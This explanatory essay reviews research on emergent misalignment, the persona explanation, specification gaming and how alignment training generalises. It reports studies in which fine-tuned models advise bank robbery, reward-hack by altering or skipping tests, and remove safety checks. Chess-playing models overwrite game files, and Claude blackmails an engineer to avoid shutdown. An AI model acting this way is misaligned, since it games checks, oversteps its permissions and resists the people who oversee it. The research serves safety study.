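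In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and tested whether any fine-tuning would cause it. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set of answers, then gave every copy 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

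The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. One copy was fine-tuned only on bad advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to get money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

The effect can occur even when the model isn't shown bad answers to copy. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, using reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model became misaligned even though it received only a score for each answer, which carries much less information than a written example.

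The change to the weights can also be small. A rank-1 adapter leaves a model's original weights unchanged and adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to one weight matrix. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. One such adapter can be enough to cause emergent misalignment, according to the review of earlier research in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). The same review distinguishes the effect from a jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with harmful requests. An emergently misaligned model may refuse those requests but still give harmful answers to innocent ones.

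### The persona explanation

Pre-training text includes the words of many kinds of writers and fictional characters, and a model has to represent how they differ to predict the text well. Wang and colleagues think that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens personas (consistent sets of traits) that make such answers likely. These personas also affect how the model answers other questions.

A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model treats its own answers as the work of one of three characters, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' theorem after seeing six examples of insecure code:

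| Character | Probability at first | Chance of writing insecure code | Probability after six examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent in everything | 99.7% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Malicious in everything | 0.2% | 80% | 66.6% |
| Decent except when writing code | 0.1% | 80% | 33.3% |

Each example makes the second and third characters eight times more likely relative to the first, so six examples make them 262,144 times more likely. But these two characters write the same code, so more examples don't change their relative odds, and the second stays twice as likely as the third. Which of the two is more likely depends on pre-training, just as the coding of the features determined which of the equally well-fitting rules the network learned in the three-feature task. Fiction contains far more villains than characters who are kind and honest except when writing Python.

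Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, so the example is only an analogy. To look for personas inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as combinations of a few simple features from a set of 2.1 million. They picked out 1,000 features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning and tested each one by steering, or adding the feature's direction to the activations. Bush and colleagues used a similar method to edit the Sokoban network's plans. The feature with the strongest effect responds to text by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned copies. Several other influential features related to sarcasm. Some of the o3-mini models also mentioned a persona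 in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

The effect was easy to reverse. After retraining on about 120 examples of secure code, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Retraining on a similar number of correct answers about health reduced the figure to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. We would expect this from the toy calculation, because good health advice is evidence against the character who is malicious in everything, but not against the one who is decent except when writing code.

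### Training on reward hacks

Developers are more likely to encourage reward hacking by accident than to deliberately reward insecure code or bad medical advice. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of reward hacking, in which code altered tests, skipped them or hard-coded the answers. They also examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks during reinforcement learning, because its grader did not detect the cheating.

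Neither model gave any misaligned answers on the 44 prompts. But compared with models that had not learned to cheat, both were more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks when doing so helped them meet another target, such as speed. GPT-4o also made up facts more often about events after its training data ended. These behaviours are much more like cheating on a test than advice to rob a bank is, so the effects of the training seem to have spread to related kinds of dishonesty without making the models broadly malicious.

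Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that reward hacking on harmless tasks generalised to misaligned behaviour, according to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026). *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) lists this study and one by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) among those in which reinforcement learning with badly specified or even seemingly harmless rewards caused emergent misalignment.

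### How robust is the effect?

Vetter and colleagues replicated the basic result in four models with public weights. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then collected 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice about the same subjects. Steering had effects similar to those in GPT-4o. In one model, adding a single feature related to jailbreaks made 62% of answers misaligned, a higher share than any of the fine-tuning produced. Steering with features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most had almost no effect.

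They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the influential features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. Perhaps answers in the assistant's role change how the model plays the assistant, while stories only teach it about villains. Wang and colleagues also found little misalignment after training on human-written data, including bad data, once they excluded models that became incoherent. So far the effect is much better established for artificial data than for text that people wrote.

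Rao and colleagues found that the length of the training examples can also matter. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers claimed. Their results come mainly from one model, but they are a reason to be cautious about the quick recovery that Wang and colleagues reported.

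In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment also varied between questions. They could partly predict how well aligned a fine-tuned model's answers would be from the activations that each question produced before fine-tuning. This fits the idea that narrow training brings out tendencies the model already had.

### Language models told to win at chess

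In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at the research group Palisade gave language models many more options than AlphaZero's network has. They told the models to win against a strong chess engine and let them enter moves through a computer's command line. According to Fortune (2025), many of the models used this access to get moves from a chess engine or overwrite the game's files. Bondarenko and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o3, often did this without prompting, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only after being told that normal play would not work.

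A system can pursue a win at chess by means other than playing moves if it has learned what files and commands are and can use them. The language models had learned this before anyone gave them a chess game, but a network trained only on chess positions could not have learned it.

This is weak evidence that the models had a goal of their own, since the goal of winning came from the user's instruction. The instruction was also ambiguous, because changing the files is cheating in a game of chess but might be the solution to a puzzle about defeating a computer program. Turner would call it an unintended solution to a task rather than a desire for reward. The experiment shows that a model may pursue a goal by a much wider range of means than its user had in mind, but not that it would keep trying to win if the user asked for something else.

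### Could a learned goal become broader?

Ngo and colleagues expect more capable models to acquire goals with a broad scope, mainly by applying what they learned in fine-tuning to situations that the fine-tuning examples didn't cover. The models may still have encountered such situations in pre-training.

InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English and could then follow them in French, which suggests that it learned a general concept of following instructions. A more advanced model might similarly learn to follow instructions in short conversations, then apply the same goal to work that takes much longer or calls for more ambitious methods. People extend their goals in this way too. They evolved to seek the approval of those around them, but some now seek it from strangers across the world or from later generations.

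The goal "follow instructions" may be easier to represent than "follow instructions in English" or "follow instructions until a certain time", so training may favour the unrestricted version. Developers might also train models directly on long tasks, such as running an organisation. Many real tasks require resources, so training on a wide range of them could repeatedly reinforce a goal of acquiring resources.

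Ngo and colleagues also take from Yudkowsky the argument that rational agents tend not to have limited goals. An agent that is already 99% sure of success might launch a much larger plan to become 99.9% sure. But this depends on what else the agent values. If success is worth 1 point, the extra certainty is worth only 0.009 points, so an agent that also values saving effort would reject the larger plan if the extra effort outweighed that gain.

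The French example is good evidence that a model can apply what it learned to a new language. It is weaker evidence that a model can do the same over longer timescales, because a French request takes no longer to answer than an English one. It also shows training working as its developers would have liked. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn several goals, including some that people want, and that the desirable goals might prevent serious misbehaviour. But they worry that a capable model pursuing an unwanted goal would find loopholes in the others. For instance, a model with the goals of making money and being honest might find profitable strategies that met its own standard of honesty but not ours.

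### When alignment training carries over

Training a model to behave well in a narrow set of situations doesn't necessarily give it a broad goal of behaving well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant did the right thing. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

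Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%. The researchers got an equally good result with a twenty-eighth as much text by using conversations in which the model advised users who faced a dilemma. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, although its training examples looked much less like the tests. The quality of the advice mattered, because the rate was 19% without a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

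The toy calculation suggests an explanation. An assistant that refuses to blackmail an engineer in a familiar kind of scenario might be decent in general, or it might have learned only how to respond to that kind of scenario. The refusal is consistent with both, but careful reasons for refusing fit general decency better.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude misbehaved because most of its safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without software tools, so in dramatic situations it fell back on what pre-training had taught it about AI in similar stories. They found that it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such benefits survived later reinforcement learning, much as the maze agents' early preferences survived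 a second stage of training.

These are unusually successful cases. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their best methods work, and that their tests cover only certain kinds of misbehaviour. It is therefore hard to predict from a training set's narrowness how far its effects will reach.

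### A goal, a persona or a set of habits?

The harmful behaviour of a fine-tuned model might come from a new goal, a changed persona or a loose set of habits. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Test | New goal | Changed persona | Loose habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask unrelated questions | Answers promote the same outcome | Answers suit the same character | Answers are bad mainly when the question resembles the training examples |
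| Block the model's first attempt | It finds another way to the outcome | It does what the character would do | It stops or repeats itself |
| Give the AI another name or role | Little changes | Behaviour may change a lot | Behaviour changes if the new prompt looks different enough |

The evidence for a new goal is weak. Most of the tests required only a single answer, so the models had no chance to show persistence in the face of obstacles. It is also hard to think of one goal that would be served by both enslaving humanity and giving a user bad medical advice. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned control or violations of privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. A single hidden goal would not obviously produce this difference.

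A changed persona explains more of the results, including why steering works and why the models' reasoning refers to characters. But a single villainous persona doesn't explain all of them. Ten features strongly influenced GPT-4o's behaviour, and different training sets activated different combinations of them. A set of habits better explains the unevenness that Zhang and colleagues found and the effects of answer length and format. A persona may itself be a group of habits that tend to occur together. If so, the two explanations differ mainly in how closely the habits are connected.

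A persona can lead to goal-directed behaviour even if the model has no new goal. In the blackmail scenario, Claude had instructions to serve American interests. In its written reasoning, it argued that it could not do this after being shut down, and that blackmail was the most effective way to prevent the shutdown. Survival was an instrumental goal, and the final goal came from the prompt. Whether the model acted on such an argument depended partly on which character it was playing.

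A better test would give an emergently misaligned model tools and a long task, then offer it several difficult ways to bring about the same harmful outcome. If it kept choosing that outcome when the name and instructions changed, it would have a goal in the behavioural sense. Researchers could also check whether it reasons about the outcome, but they can't rely on what it writes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

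### Why a chess network is different

An AlphaZero network fine-tuned on subtly losing moves would probably play worse in other positions too, and might even learn to lose on purpose. But it could not start recommending bank robbery, because it has no concept of a bank and no output that could describe one. The persona explanation requires a model to have learned about malicious characters before fine-tuning. Ngo and colleagues' argument likewise relies on the model already having concepts general enough to apply outside the fine-tuning examples.

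A narrow network might still show a small version of the effect within its own task. The network Karvonen studied had learned to estimate players' ratings from written records of chess games. If someone fine-tuned it on games with blunders only in the opening, it might begin to imitate a weak player in the endgame as well. This surprising generalisation from narrow data would resemble a change of persona, although the only personas available would be kinds of chess player.

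We can't tell which evidence applies to a system just from what it does for its users. Two programs might both only recommend chess moves, even though one learned chess from random weights and the other is a language model fine-tuned on games. The difference would matter if their owners later connected them to a command line, because the language model might already be able to use it to change the score.
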